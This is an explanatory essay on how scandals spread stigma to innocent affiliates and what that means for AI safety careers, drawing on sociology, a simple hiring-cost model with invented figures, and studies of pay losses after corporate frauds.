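# How scandals by association affect careers in AI safety

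## Stigma by association and the AI safety workforce

AI safety aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some people in the field study how to make AI systems do what humans intend, some test those systems for dangerous abilities, and some work on law and policy. Suppose a tester has worked at a small non-profit for four years when a court convicts its main donor of fraud. The tester never met the donor and knew nothing about the fraud. The conviction could still affect who hires the tester next and whether the tester wants to stay in AI safety.

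Stigma by association is the loss of standing a person suffers because of a link to someone else's actual or alleged wrongdoing. An innocent affiliate is a current or former employee, grantee or collaborator of a disgraced person or organisation who took no part in the wrongdoing. Researchers have measured what happens to innocent affiliates in business, science and film, but very little of this research covers AI safety. Most claims about how such stigma affects AI safety careers are therefore inferred from other fields, and their reliability depends on how similar the labour markets are.

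### How discredit spreads

The idea of stigma by association goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1963 described stigma as a discrediting mark that spoils a person's identity in the eyes of others. Goffman noticed that the discredit spreads to the person's companions. The loyal spouse of a mental patient, the daughter of an ex-convict and the family of the hangman all bear some of it, and Goffman called their share a courtesy stigma. It weakens with distance, so the friends of the hangman's family bear only a little. Goffman also observed that this gives people a reason to avoid or break off ties that carry discredit. An employer may therefore turn down a candidate they think well of because they don't want to be discredited too.

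Even a trivial association can lower people's opinion of someone. *Dual Psychological Processes Underlying Public Stigma and the Implications for Reducing Stigma* (Reeder and Pryor, 2008) describes an experiment in which people watched a man interview for a job and rated his qualifications lower simply because he was sitting next to an obese woman. Reeder and Pryor attribute this to automatic association, which is instant and does not depend on what the observer believes to be true. Slower, deliberate thinking can correct it. In another experiment, people read about a little girl who had caught HIV from a blood transfusion, and those who responded after a 15-second delay judged her more kindly than those who responded at once. The delay made no difference when the person described was a drug abuser.

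Facts that clear a person help, at least when people stop to think about them. These reactions to illness and body weight were quick, but a hiring committee has weeks to decide, so one might expect it to clear an innocent candidate.

Stigma depends partly on what people expect others to think, a point that Groysberg, Lin and Serafeim (2017) take from Goffman and later theorists in *Does Financial Misconduct Affect the Future Compensation of Alumni Managers?* An employer can be convinced that a candidate is innocent and still worry about clients, donors or reporters who have not looked into the case. Groysberg and colleagues found lower pay even among executives who had left a company before its misconduct began. Management scholars call the workplace version of Goffman's idea "demographic stigma", the stigma of belonging to a discredited industry or organisation. Danielle E. Warren, a researcher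 who uses the term in Pacific Standard's *Are Ties to a Notorious Institution a Career Killer?*, gives the example of an innocent employee of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

### The work and the people who do it

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. They design training methods, look for ways to supervise models that may outperform their supervisors, and study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Most of them work at the large AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), at non-profits such as Redwood Research, or in university groups.

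People in evaluation roles test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as being able to help with a cyberattack or deceiving their operators. Some work at AI companies, and others at non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research. Others work in government, at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

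Policy staff draft rules, advise officials and explain the technology to legislators. Think tanks, advocacy groups, AI companies and governments hire them. Some government posts require a particular citizenship or a security clearance, and much of the work depends on getting along with politicians of every party.

Association with a scandal would probably hurt people in some AI safety jobs more than others. Other researchers can check an alignment result regardless of who produced it. An evaluator's verdict is worth less if outsiders suspect the evaluator's loyalties, and a policy adviser can do little of the job if half the legislature distrusts them. This is an inference from the nature of the work, and nobody has measured the differences.

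People in these jobs move through a talent pipeline in which they hear of the field, train, apply, get hired, stay and become senior. Many first hear of the field through a university student group. Training often means a fellowship, a few months of research supervised by an experienced mentor. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet technical programmes alone expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026. The shortage is later in the pipeline, where organisations struggle to find heads of operations, seasoned political operators, and experienced researchers who can work unsupervised and train junior colleagues.

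If the stigma from a scandal frightens off a hundred applicants, the fellowships will still fill their places, but the field has no quick way to replace ten people who can each supervise a team. Here, "diversion" means an experienced person moving to or choosing work outside AI safety because of stigma or the fear of it.

The fullest recent count of the AI safety workforce, from September 2025, found about 1,100 full-time equivalents at some 110 organisations, roughly 600 of them in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. A similar count in 2022 found 400. Both figures are rough. The 2025 count relies largely on organisations' websites, and it misses many Chinese groups and academics who do safety research without calling it that. It also includes some centres that spend only part of their time on AI safety, but it probably undercounts the field overall. Olson (2026), in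 *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated safety staffing in the industry and concluded that these staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people.

The evaluation workforce is smaller still. In the 2025 count, the three specialist organisations (METR, Apollo Research and the technical side of the UK institute) had 100 people in total, and CAISI had ten. These figures exclude evaluators inside the AI companies. Fifteen departures from the three specialists would be 15% of their staff.

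### Effective altruism and the field's money

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and it was an early source of money and staff for AI safety. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. The founders wanted to choose causes by calculating which ones save the most lives, or do the most good, per dollar. Some adherents came to think that advanced AI could bring enormous benefits but could also destroy humanity. They therefore saw AI safety as one of the most important causes, and many of them went to work on it at the leading AI companies.

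Effective altruism and AI safety overlap but are different. Effective altruists also give to global health and animal welfare. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, calls it "false to say EA is AI safety" and points out that global health and development has for years received much more of the movement's money. Working in AI safety doesn't make someone an effective altruist either, but no one can settle who is one, because the movement has no leader or spokesperson and people drift in and out of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is reputed to have been a key figure in its early days and now keeps his distance from it.

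Much of the field's philanthropic money comes from one place. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists $409 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The next largest funder on the list, Longview Philanthropy, moved $60 million. Add up every funder with a figure for that year and Coefficient's share is about 72%. Some of its grants went to catastrophic risks other than AI, but without the fund most likely to include them the share is still about two-thirds. (This is donated money only. The AI companies and governments pay their own safety staff.)

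The smaller funders are less separate than they look in a list. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and the rest came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both men are also backing a newer grant platform, Lightcone Commons. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, which has in turn made more than 1,200 small grants, many to newcomers. Someone who takes a few thousand dollars from BlueDot to try out a project is therefore linked, through Coefficient, to one of the field's largest donors, perhaps without knowing it.

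One scandal can affect many people through chains like this. The clearest case so far is the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency businesses funded until they collapsed in November 2022.

Funding may be becoming less concentrated. Manifund's expected amounts for 2026 put Coefficient's share at a little over half, down from the year before. Its true share of AI safety money is smaller, because its billion dollars for that year covers all catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is second with $250 million, up from nothing in 2025. More funders give an innocent affiliate more places to seek money, unless the funders all become wary at the same time, which could happen because several of them share donors and advisers.

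### Links through an employer, a funder or a movement

An employer is the most visible link because it appears on a candidate's CV. But the CV also gives dates and a job title, so a careful reader can check whether the candidate was there when the wrongdoing happened and had any part in the work concerned.

A grant is a looser connection. Few grantees see their donor's accounts, and most could not have known about a fraud that auditors and investors missed. But grantees did take the money, and an unsympathetic observer may ask why nobody looked harder at its source.

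A person's tie to a movement is often informal. They may have gone to a conference, signed a giving pledge at nineteen or written a few posts on a forum. No contract shows when the tie began, and there is no job to resign from to end it. This makes the tie easy to deny but also hard to disprove once someone has alleged it. Many people in AI safety have more than one kind of tie at once. The tester described at the start would be an example if the disgraced donor was also a prominent effective altruist.

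### Stigma, displacement and loss of faith

A scandal can end someone's career in AI safety without any stigma. When a donor's money disappears, projects stop and non-profits lay people off, just as they would if the donor had honestly gone broke. This is displacement, the loss of income or work because an organisation shrank or closed. It can look like stigma from outside, particularly when many displaced people apply for the same few jobs and most hear nothing back.

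People also leave because they no longer believe in the work. A researcher who joined out of admiration for a movement's leaders and then saw one of them go to prison may decide that the leaders' reasoning about AI deserves no more trust than their ethics. This is not stigma, since employers might still be eager to hire the researcher, and better reference letters would not prevent the departure.

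All of these departures look the same in a headcount, which shows only that someone worked in the field one year and not the next. To separate them, a researcher would need to compare people from a disgraced organisation with similar people from one that closed for blameless reasons. Both groups lost their jobs, so displacement could not explain any extra difficulty in the first group. Lost faith still could, and to rule that out the researcher would have to know who applied for new jobs in the field and how employers responded.

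Stigma can deter people from applying for jobs, so even a list of applications would miss some of its effects. *Scandal, Associative Stigma, and Sorting in Labor Markets* combines employment records with experiments on workers and employers. In the records, people whose managers had been caught in misconduct tended to move to organisations that also had a history of managerial misconduct. The experiments suggest that apprehension about stigma contributes to this pattern. The equivalent in AI safety would be an evaluator who feels sure a government institute would reject them and takes a job at a bank without applying, which leaves the institute with no record of a rejection.

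### Proven wrongdoing and political hostility

A fraud conviction establishes who did what and when, which gives innocent affiliates a way to show they weren't involved. People caught up in a political dispute have no such record to point to. In 2026, Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism as a dangerous ideology behind calls to regulate AI, and no court will rule on whether someone took part in an ideology.

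In *Against all odds*, Hudson (2008) distinguishes event-stigma, which comes from something that happened, from core-stigma, which comes from what an organisation is, and argues that an organisation can recover only from the first. The FTX fraud was an event, but hostility to effective altruism as such is closer to core-stigma because critics object to what people believe, and time alone does not resolve that objection.

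But Hudson also stresses that different audiences judge the same organisation differently. Political hostility may therefore harm careers less than association with fraud, since hardly anyone admires a fraud but many employers think well of the organisations that the administration dislikes. A few years at Anthropic could hurt someone's job prospects in Washington while improving them in London. This is an inconvenience for someone whose skills are useful anywhere, but it could end that line of work for a specialist in American policy, who has only one government to advise.

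## How employers weigh a candidate's link to a scandal

An employer who sees a disgraced organisation on a CV has to guess whether the candidate was involved, decide whether to investigate, and consider what other people will think of the hire. The employer then rejects the candidate, makes a lower offer, or makes the same offer anyone else would have received. Nobody has studied how AI safety employers make these decisions. The evidence comes from executive recruitment, experiments, and research on people with criminal records, whose stigma comes from their own conduct and is presumably harder to overcome than stigma by association.

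### Noticing the link and guessing at guilt

Some employers reject candidates as soon as they notice the link. George Serafeim, who worked with Groysberg and Lin to study executives' pay after scandals, told Money (2018) that firms sometimes say "we're not hiring from Lehman Brothers", the investment bank that failed in 2008, and make no exceptions. Such a rule is easy to apply, but it ignores every fact that might distinguish one former employee from another.

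An employer without a rule has to guess, and the guess depends partly on the wrongdoer's rank. In *Moral Suspicion Trickles Down*, Sawaoka and Monin asked people to judge "Luke", a job applicant with a mostly positive reference from a financial firm where someone had committed fraud. Participants were less willing to recommend hiring him if the fraudster was a senior executive than if it was an entry-level employee. Nothing suggested that Luke and the fraudster had ever worked together or known each other, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Suspicion Trickles Down the Corporate Ladder*.

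The participants' guess has some basis. A dishonest chief executive affects more people than a dishonest clerk does. Serafeim says that hiring managers worry about how the culture at such an executive's company affected its employees, though they don't think all of them are guilty. An AI company might wonder, for instance, whether an evaluator from a disgraced lab had got used to reporting the results that managers wanted. Proof that the evaluator didn't know about the fraud wouldn't answer that question, but their past reports might.

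Employers also draw conclusions from how a candidate left their last job. Gibbons and Katz (1991), in *Layoffs and Lemons*, start from the idea that a firm knows its own staff better than outsiders do. When the firm keeps someone, other employers take that as a good sign and bid up that person's wage. At that wage, the weaker staff would cost more than they are worth, so the firm lays them off. Other employers understand this and offer laid-off people less. But when a whole plant closes, good and bad workers all lose their jobs, so other employers can't infer anything about a worker's ability from the job loss.

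Gibbons and Katz tested this on white-collar workers in American surveys from 1984 and 1986. Pay fell by 5.5 percentage points more for laid-off workers than for similar workers whose plants had closed. The laid-off workers also stayed unemployed about 25% longer, although Gibbons and Katz attribute only part of that to employers' inferences. The two groups had earned about the same before they lost their jobs, which counts against the simpler explanation that the laid-off workers were visibly worse all along. Hu and Taber later found that the predicted difference in pay losses held only for white men.

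When an organisation collapses in a scandal, everyone loses their job, as in a plant closing, so losing it is no evidence against anyone. If the organisation survives and dismisses only some of its staff, a new employer will suppose that it had reasons for choosing them. An innocent person dismissed in a hasty clean-up could therefore do worse than someone whose employer collapsed. The comparison with plant closings is limited, because Gibbons and Katz's work on layoffs and plant closings was about ability. A scandal also raises doubts about people's honesty, and a collapse doesn't settle them, because the guilty and the innocent lose their jobs together.

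### A model of the decision

A small model combines these considerations. Let V be how much more the candidate is worth to the employer than the next-best applicant, at the usual salary. Let p be the chance that the candidate was involved in the wrongdoing, and L the employer's loss from hiring a guilty person. Let c be the cost of establishing that the candidate was not involved, and r the loss the employer expects because others disapprove of the hire, even when it knows the candidate is innocent.

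Hiring without a check is worth V − pL − r. Running a perfect check and hiring the candidate only if they are innocent is worth (1 − p)(V − r) − c. Turning the candidate down is worth zero, because the employer hires the next-best applicant instead.

Suppose, using invented figures, that V is $30,000, p is 2%, L is $1,000,000 and c is $10,000. If r is $5,000, hiring unchecked is worth $5,000 and checking first is worth $14,500, so the employer checks first and hires if the result is clean. If r is $25,000, hiring unchecked is worth −$15,000 and checking first is worth −$5,100, so the employer turns the candidate down without checking, despite a 98% chance that the candidate is innocent. After a clean result the hire would be worth only $5,000, which is less than the $10,000 cost of the check.

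Checking a candidate is better than hiring without a check when p(L − V + r) is greater than c. If r is $5,000, the employer would do better to hire without checking unless the chance of guilt is above about 1%.

Real checks aren't perfect, but they can still be worthwhile. If the check missed a quarter of guilty candidates, checking first would still be worth $9,625 when r is $5,000. A more serious problem is that people gather too little information before they judge, which can hurt candidates who start under suspicion the most. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) reports an experiment where gathering too little information amplified discrimination, even when evaluators gave each group the same amount of attention.

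Some resistance to hiring a candidate can remain even after an investigation clears them. Hersch and Viscusi (2026), in *Employment Harm from Disclosure of Investigations of Workplace Misconduct and Sexual Harassment*, asked 3,568 Americans, nearly all of them employed, to imagine a vacancy in their own workgroup and rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they would oppose calling back a qualified applicant. Among participants who rated every type of applicant and seemed to have read the scale correctly, opposition averaged 4.1 for applicants with no allegations against them and 12.1 for those whom an investigation had fully cleared of general misconduct. It averaged 40.0 when the investigation had found "insufficient" evidence and 82.7 when the employer had suspended the applicant. Opposition to the cleared applicants was higher among participants who had a say in hiring at work (14.1) than among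 the others (9.3).

These applicants had faced accusations themselves, so an innocent affiliate should meet less opposition. But few affiliates get a formal clearance. Usually someone investigates and finds nothing, which a sceptical colleague may treat more like "insufficient evidence" than a clearance. More people also hear about an investigation than about its result. Hersch and Viscusi point out that witnesses know whom the employer investigated and why, but don't learn the conclusion.

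### What the employer expects others to think

The participants in that experiment played the candidate's future colleagues, whose objections are part of r. A manager has to anticipate those objections and the reactions of clients, donors and the press, but may not share any of them. *Indirect Influence of Prejudice* (Vial, Bosak and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how this happens with prejudice against women. In one study, hiring managers imagined filling a post that reported to a chief executive. Those who thought it their job to find people who would fit in were less likely to choose a woman if they learned that the chief executive was sexist. The managers' own attitudes did not predict whether they accommodated the chief executive's prejudice.

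Managers can also misjudge the people they are trying to please. Owsley (2024) ran an online experiment in which hiring managers earned a bonus for choosing the same worker as a client. The managers overestimated how much clients would discriminate against women and hired fewer women as a result, though not as few as their predictions implied. Even managers with hiring experience did this. If employers make the same mistake about scandals, some of their refusals to hire are errors. In the worked example, an employer that puts r at $25,000 when it is $5,000 forgoes a hire worth $14,500.

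Sometimes, though, onlookers do object. In *The transferal of criminal record stigma in the employment context*, Shi and Denver (2025) found in a nationwide American survey that people were less likely to choose a restaurant with a scheme for hiring people with convictions. When the records mattered to respondents, it was mostly for practical reasons, often safety. Messages meant to reduce the stigma did not persuade them.

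Doubts about an AI evaluator's loyalties could be practical in the same way, so an employer may have reasons beyond gossip to take them seriously.

### Lower offers and private clearance

Groysberg and colleagues argue that an employer often has a reason to offer a candidate less even when a background check finds nothing wrong. The employer pays for the check and learns the result privately. Other employers see only the name on the CV and would have to pay for their own checks before they could compete, so the first employer can hire the candidate for less. Groysberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the pay penalty they measured, which averaged about 4%.

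Suppose that in the model r is $5,000 and two employers value the candidate equally. One has already run its check and would gain $25,000 by hiring an innocent candidate at the usual salary. Its rival must still spend $10,000 on a check with a 2% chance of a bad result, so it can raise its offer by at most about $14,800. The first employer matches that and keeps the remaining $10,200. If the result had been public, competition would have raised the candidate's pay by the full $25,000.

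On average that $10,200 just repays the first employer for its check, so the candidate ends up paying for it. Serafeim likewise told Money that vetting is expensive and "the cost is being transferred to the candidate." Groysberg and colleagues suggest that some employers are also willing to exploit the stigma. To do that, an employer needs both private knowledge and rivals who stay away altogether, as they do when they refuse to hire anyone from Lehman, because a candidate with no other offers has little to bargain with.

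Groysberg and colleagues drew partly on interviews with executive search consultants, who recruit senior staff for companies. One said that private equity firms, which buy companies to run and then sell them, were the most forgiving employers. According to InvestmentNews' *Your pay could suffer in the wake of your company's corporate scandal* (2016), the recruiter said these firms would go "deep, deep, deep" to separate what the person did from what the institution did. This fits the model, because private equity firms investigate companies for a living, so one more investigation takes little extra effort, and few members of the public follow whom they hire.

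Jeanne Branthover, a partner at the search company DHR International, described the employer's thinking more bluntly to InvestmentNews as "we're going to pay you what we think you'll take". She has also seen mid-level people rejected over scandals they had nothing to do with, and says that executives who can't get past one may have to take a "rehab job" at a less well-known company. The advice to candidates is to keep the employer on the CV and raise the subject first, briefly and without sounding defensive. Including dates and the names of referees also makes the account easier to check.

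A weakness of the private-clearance argument is that an offer from an employer known to check carefully is itself evidence of innocence, much as being kept on is evidence of ability in Gibbons and Katz's model. If the candidate shows that offer to a rival employer, the rival learns the result of the check without doing its own. Private clearance should therefore depress pay most where offers stay secret, or where outsiders can't tell whether an employer checked or just took a chance. It should also matter less once the candidate has held the new job for a while, although Money notes that a low starting salary can hold down later raises.

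AI safety is a small field where many people have worked together, so an employer there could probably confirm with a few phone calls that a candidate had no part in the wrongdoing. A bank or a government department would find this harder. If so, a candidate who did nothing wrong should have better job prospects inside the field than outside it, at least when the employer isn't afraid of what its donors will think.

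### Reasonable caution and fear of onlookers

Setting r to zero shows how much of a refusal comes from fear of onlookers, because it tests whether the employer would hire the person if nobody else would ever know. In the worked example the employer would, because checking and hiring would be worth $19,400. The refusal at $25,000 therefore comes entirely from what the employer expects others to think. Suspicion is usually a reason to check a candidate rather than refuse them. With r at zero and a perfect check available for $10,000, the employer should refuse outright only if the chance of guilt is above two-thirds.

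That changes when no check can settle the matter, such as when the employer doubts a candidate's loyalties rather than whether they signed a document. The employer must then either hire on trust or refuse, and with these figures it should refuse anyone whose chance of guilt is above 3%.

Refusing to hire can also make sense when the candidate is easy to replace. If V is $5,000 instead of $30,000, the employer loses $5,100 by checking first and $15,000 by hiring unchecked, even with no onlookers. A new fellowship graduate competing with dozens of similar people could be in this position, although a junior hire can probably do less damage, which would lower L.

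Studies of real employers suggest that they have several motives. In *Scandal, Associative Stigma, and Sorting in Labor Markets*, subordinates tended to suffer a heavier penalty when their manager's misconduct was professional than when it was personal. Employers seem to infer that the subordinates may have been involved, since a manager is more likely to need help from staff to falsify accounts than to misbehave in private. That inference is harder to apply to the executives studied by Groysberg and colleagues, who were paid less even though they had left before the misconduct and could hardly have taken part. Employers must have been worried about the company's culture, how the hire would look to others, or the effort of confirming that the candidate wasn't involved.

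*Employer aversion to criminal records* describes an experiment in which employers judged applicants with records more harshly than applicants whose similar behaviour had come to light in other ways, such as on social media. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how the employers expected each applicant to behave in future, and it was clearest for higher-status jobs. The record itself counted against applicants, beyond what it revealed about their conduct. A notorious name on a CV might also count against a candidate in this way, though the experiment did not test that.

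Another test is whether the penalty fades over time. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) distinguishes accurate beliefs, mistaken beliefs and distaste as causes of discrimination, and describes a theory in which an observer can tell them apart by watching how evaluations change as a person builds a record. If a former employee of a disgraced organisation does good work elsewhere for two years and the penalty disappears, employers had probably been unsure about the person. If it persists, distaste or fear of what others will think becomes the more likely explanation.

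### Which remedies change the decision

Return to the candidate whom the employer turned down when r was $25,000, and change one invented figure at a time.

| Change | Hire unchecked | Check first | Employer's best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −$15,000 | −$5,100 | Refuse |
| p falls from 2% to 0.1% | $4,000 | −$5,005 | Hire unchecked |
| L falls from $1,000,000 to $100,000 | $3,000 | −$5,100 | Hire unchecked |
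| c falls from $10,000 to $2,000 | −$15,000 | $2,900 | Check and hire |
| r falls from $25,000 to $15,000 | −$5,000 | $4,700 | Check and hire |

A published inquiry that names who took part lowers the probability, as employers see it, that anyone else was involved. Insurance, a probation period or limits on a new hire's duties reduce the employer's loss if the hire turns out to have been involved. A trusted record of clearance that any employer can consult makes candidates easier to check. It should also raise cleared candidates' pay, because rival employers can see the same information and compete to hire them.

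Employers respond to measures like these, at least for people with criminal records. *Increasing the Demand for Workers with a Criminal Record* (Cullen, Dobbie and Hoffman, 2022) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 American businesses on a staffing platform, where their answers affected which workers could take their jobs. Initially, 39% were willing to accept people with records. That share rose by about 12 percentage points with insurance covering up to $5,000 of damage, by 11 when workers needed one good performance review, and by 21 when anyone arrested or convicted in the past year was excluded.

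Wage subsidies had much less effect and would have had to cover about 80% of wages to match the insurance. In the model, by contrast, a pay cut of about $5,200 would be enough to turn the refusal into an offer. The comparison is loose because the platform's jobs were short and mostly entry-level, but it suggests that an innocent affiliate may not gain much by offering to work for less. A shortage of workers helped far more, as 68% of the businesses would accept people with records when they had trouble filling a job. The shortage of experienced AI safety researchers may protect senior people in the same way.

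The hardest figure to change is r, because it depends on people outside the hiring process. In Owsley's experiment, some hiring managers learned that women had outperformed men on the task and that clients had seen the same information. These managers expected less discrimination from clients and hired more women. Similarly, a public exoneration might change r as well as p, because the employer knows that its donors and critics have had the chance to read it. Even a glowing private reference can't change r in this way. If r is greater than V ($30,000 in the example), proof of innocence won't get the candidate hired at the usual salary unless it also changes what onlookers think.

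## Pay and job losses after company frauds

The best measurements of stigma by association come from company accounting scandals. American regulators publish which companies misstated their earnings and in which years, so researchers can look for those companies on CVs, in payroll records and on LinkedIn. Nobody has compiled a similar list for AI safety.

### Executives who left before the misconduct

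Groysberg and colleagues obtained records of 2,034 executive job moves between 2004 and 2011 from a large recruitment firm. About half were to jobs at vice-president level or higher. About 18% of the executives, or roughly 370 people, had worked for a company that misstated its earnings after they left. No legal case implicated any of them.

Because the recruitment firm knew what each executive earned before and after the move, Groysberg and colleagues could compare executives with and without a tainted company on their CV who had similar past pay, experience and new jobs. According to Radical Compliance's *The Salary Penalty for Misconduct*, those from tainted companies received 4.6% less. The penalty was 5.6% if the company had corrected its accounts within the previous nine years, and 9.9% for executives who worked in finance. The 4.6% average includes the recent cases, so the penalty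 for older cases must be smaller.

The same researchers gave a slightly lower overall figure in the Harvard Business Review, "nearly 4% less than their peers" (quoted in Ethical Systems' *The Scandal Effect*). The gap probably comes from the choice of statistical model, since Choi and Gipper (2019), in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees*, describe the estimates in the Groysberg working paper as ranging from 4% to 6% depending on the model. RealKM's *The impact scandal has on your career* (2018) puts the 4% at around $12,000 a year, which implies that these executives earned about $300,000.

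Accounts differ on who suffered the 10% penalty. InvestmentNews attributed it to executives from financial services firms, but Groysberg and colleagues' own summary refers to the finance function, meaning people who manage a company's money and accounts in any industry. A finance director works closer to where someone would falsify accounts than a bank's head of marketing does. InvestmentNews also reports a penalty of 7% for women and 3% for men. Groysberg and colleagues speculate that women from scandal companies, particularly in male-dominated industries, negotiate less hard. The figures for women and for finance staff are less certain than the average because each covers only part of the group of 370.

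This study comes close to isolating stigma because the executives already worked elsewhere when the misconduct happened. The disgraced company couldn't have laid them off as it shrank, and they couldn't have helped to falsify its accounts. Companies prone to misconduct may have hired weaker executives all along, but those executives would probably have earned less before the move too, and the comparison accounts for past pay.

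Allowing for past pay may also hide some of the damage. If an executive had already changed jobs once since the scandal, the salary from that job might include an earlier penalty, and the study would treat it as normal pay. The data also contain only completed moves, which is a bigger gap. Radical Compliance's *More Thoughts on the Misconduct Penalty* points out that candidates whom recruiters never considered don't appear at all. If, for example, one in ten tainted executives went a whole year without a job because of the scandal and the rest lost 4.6% of their pay, the average loss that year would be about 14%.

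A senior alignment researcher negotiating a salary with an AI company is in a fairly similar position to these executives. A 4.6% cut on $300,000 would be $13,800 a year, which is unwelcome but seems unlikely to drive many people out of the field. But a government office with a fixed pay scale has little room to offer a policy analyst less. If it had doubts about the analyst, it would have to refuse to hire them, and the study has no data on refusals.

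The finance result suggests that the type of scandal also matters. If an AI company had falsified its safety tests, its former evaluators would be in roughly the same position as finance executives after an accounting fraud. If a donor had stolen money, a grantee who studies neural networks would be much further from the wrongdoing. This comparison extrapolates from one kind of misconduct to another, and it doesn't address the objection that the grantee benefited from the stolen money.

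### Everyone on the payroll

Choi and Gipper, accounting researchers at Stanford, studied whole workforces using confidential US Census records that follow people's pay from one employer to the next. They identified frauds from cases where the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, took action over seriously misstated accounts. Their November 2019 draft covers about 200 frauds and 414,000 workers. Walsh (2021), in *The Trickle-Down Tragedy of Corporate Fraud*, gives the figures as about 150 firms and 362,000 people.

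The design is a matched comparison. For each fraudulent firm, Choi and Gipper chose an honest one in the same industry that had looked similar the year before the fraud began. They matched firms on size, profitability, debt, growth in staff and the value that investors put on the firm relative to its assets. They then compared changes in pay:

effect of the fraud = (change in pay for the fraudulent firm's workers) − (change in pay for the matched firm's workers)

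For example, if pay rose by 1% in the first group and 10% in the second, the estimated effect would be a loss of nine percentage points. Comparing changes in pay instead of levels removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one firm always having paid more. The comparison covers up to three years of fraud and the six years after it, and includes people who moved to other employers.

In the November 2019 draft, workers at fraudulent firms earned about 9% less on average during and after the fraud than the matched workers. They left their employer at a 12% higher rate. The abstract of an earlier version of *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees*, which the Census Bureau issued as a working paper, gives the loss as "about 50% of cumulative annual wages". Walsh interprets this as half of what the workers would have earned over the following decade.

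That interpretation is almost certainly wrong. To lose half of a decade's earnings, workers would have to earn half as much as their peers throughout the decade. Even mass layoffs don't usually reduce earnings that much. Choi and Gipper cite a study of long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms. The workers' pay fell by 40% at first and 25% in the long run. Everyone in that group had lost a job, whereas the average for the fraudulent firms includes people who kept theirs.

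The phrase makes sense if it means the total shortfall over all the years, as a share of one year's pay. On that reading, the workers lost about half a year's pay over nine years, or between 5% and 6% a year. For someone earning $60,000 a year, the loss is about $30,000, not $300,000. The November draft's 9% a year would total about 81% of one year's pay, which is larger but of the same order of magnitude.

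The records also leave out people who became self-employed, stayed out of work or moved to a state the study didn't cover (the draft covered 23). Choi and Gipper excluded anyone who earned less than $2,000 in a year, so a full year of unemployment doesn't count as a loss. These omissions probably make the damage look smaller. The choice of frauds may make it look larger, because the regulator tends to pursue cases that attract attention, and employees of those companies may suffer more than those of an obscure one.

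### Why the low-paid lost most

The bottom 90% of earners at fraudulent firms lost proportionally more than the top 10%, even though the top group was far more likely to include the people who committed the fraud. The explanation starts before the fraud was discovered, when these companies grew instead of cutting staff as struggling companies normally do. In their draft, Choi and Gipper found that headcount rose as employees from before the fraud left and were replaced by a larger number of lower-paid workers. They suggest that executives did this to make the company look as if it was thriving without spending much more on wages.

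Workers at a company in open trouble can start looking for other jobs, but most workers at a fraudulent company have no way to know they should, because they see the same false accounts as everyone else. Most of the lost pay occurs after the fraud is exposed, when the company reverses its expansion. Thousands of people with similar skills then look for work at once. WorldCom, the telecommunications company that admitted a multibillion-dollar accounting fraud in 2002, cut 17,000 jobs in a single day.

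Pay fell much further in places with few employers in the same industry. Choi told Walsh that higher-paid workers can more easily move to where the jobs are, while lower-paid workers have to take what the local market offers. WorldCom had its headquarters in Clinton, Mississippi, which has few other telecommunications companies.

This pattern looks more like displacement than stigma. If new employers had mainly been worried about guilt, senior staff should have lost the most, and among the executives in the Groysberg study the penalty did rise with seniority. Both results make sense if stigma mostly affects people senior enough to be suspected, and displacement those who can't easily move.

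These losses were worst in small labour markets, and AI safety is one because it has few specialist employers. If one of the three specialist evaluation organisations failed, its staff would compete for jobs at the other two. But many of them could get well-paid work elsewhere in the AI industry. Choi and Gipper found that displaced workers were more likely to leave their industry, and an evaluator who did so might earn more. A wage study would then show no harm, although the field had lost an experienced person.

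A policy analyst probably has fewer well-paid alternatives than an engineer, and an office manager at a safety non-profit may have fewer still. The fraud study's results for low-paid workers are a reason for concern about such staff, who get little attention when people in the field worry about losing researchers. The comparison is loose, since junior employees at safety organisations are often young, well educated and willing to move.

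### Finance chiefs and accountants

Some innocent people work so close to a fraud that outsiders find it hard to believe they knew nothing. *Fraud Firms' Non-Implicated CFOs* (Condie, Convery and Zehms, 2022) examined chief financial officers (CFOs) at companies that committed fraud. Investigators did not implicate the CFO in about a third of the cases it covered from 2005 to 2014, according to a University of Delaware summary. These CFOs still left their jobs at a higher rate, especially if they had held the job before the fraud began. Once the news became public, they also had more trouble finding new ones.

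The role of publicity is good evidence that being linked to a fraud did some harm in itself, because a newspaper story changes what employers know but not whether the CFO was guilty. But the news usually hurts the company too, and executives from failing companies have trouble finding work even when nobody has broken the law. Condie and colleagues conclude that employers don't fully distinguish between association with a fraud and a company's general performance. Some CFOs in the group may also have been guilty but escaped detection, while others had exposed the fraud.

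In *Labor Market Outcomes of Restatements for Corporate Accountants*, Jiang and Shen (2026) used LinkedIn to follow accountants at 201 companies that issued restatements, or corrections to published accounts, between 2004 and 2014. None of these restatements involved fraud. After the announcement, the accountants left at a higher rate than human resources staff at the same companies and were less likely to move to a more senior job elsewhere. The results were similar in a comparison with accountants at matched companies.

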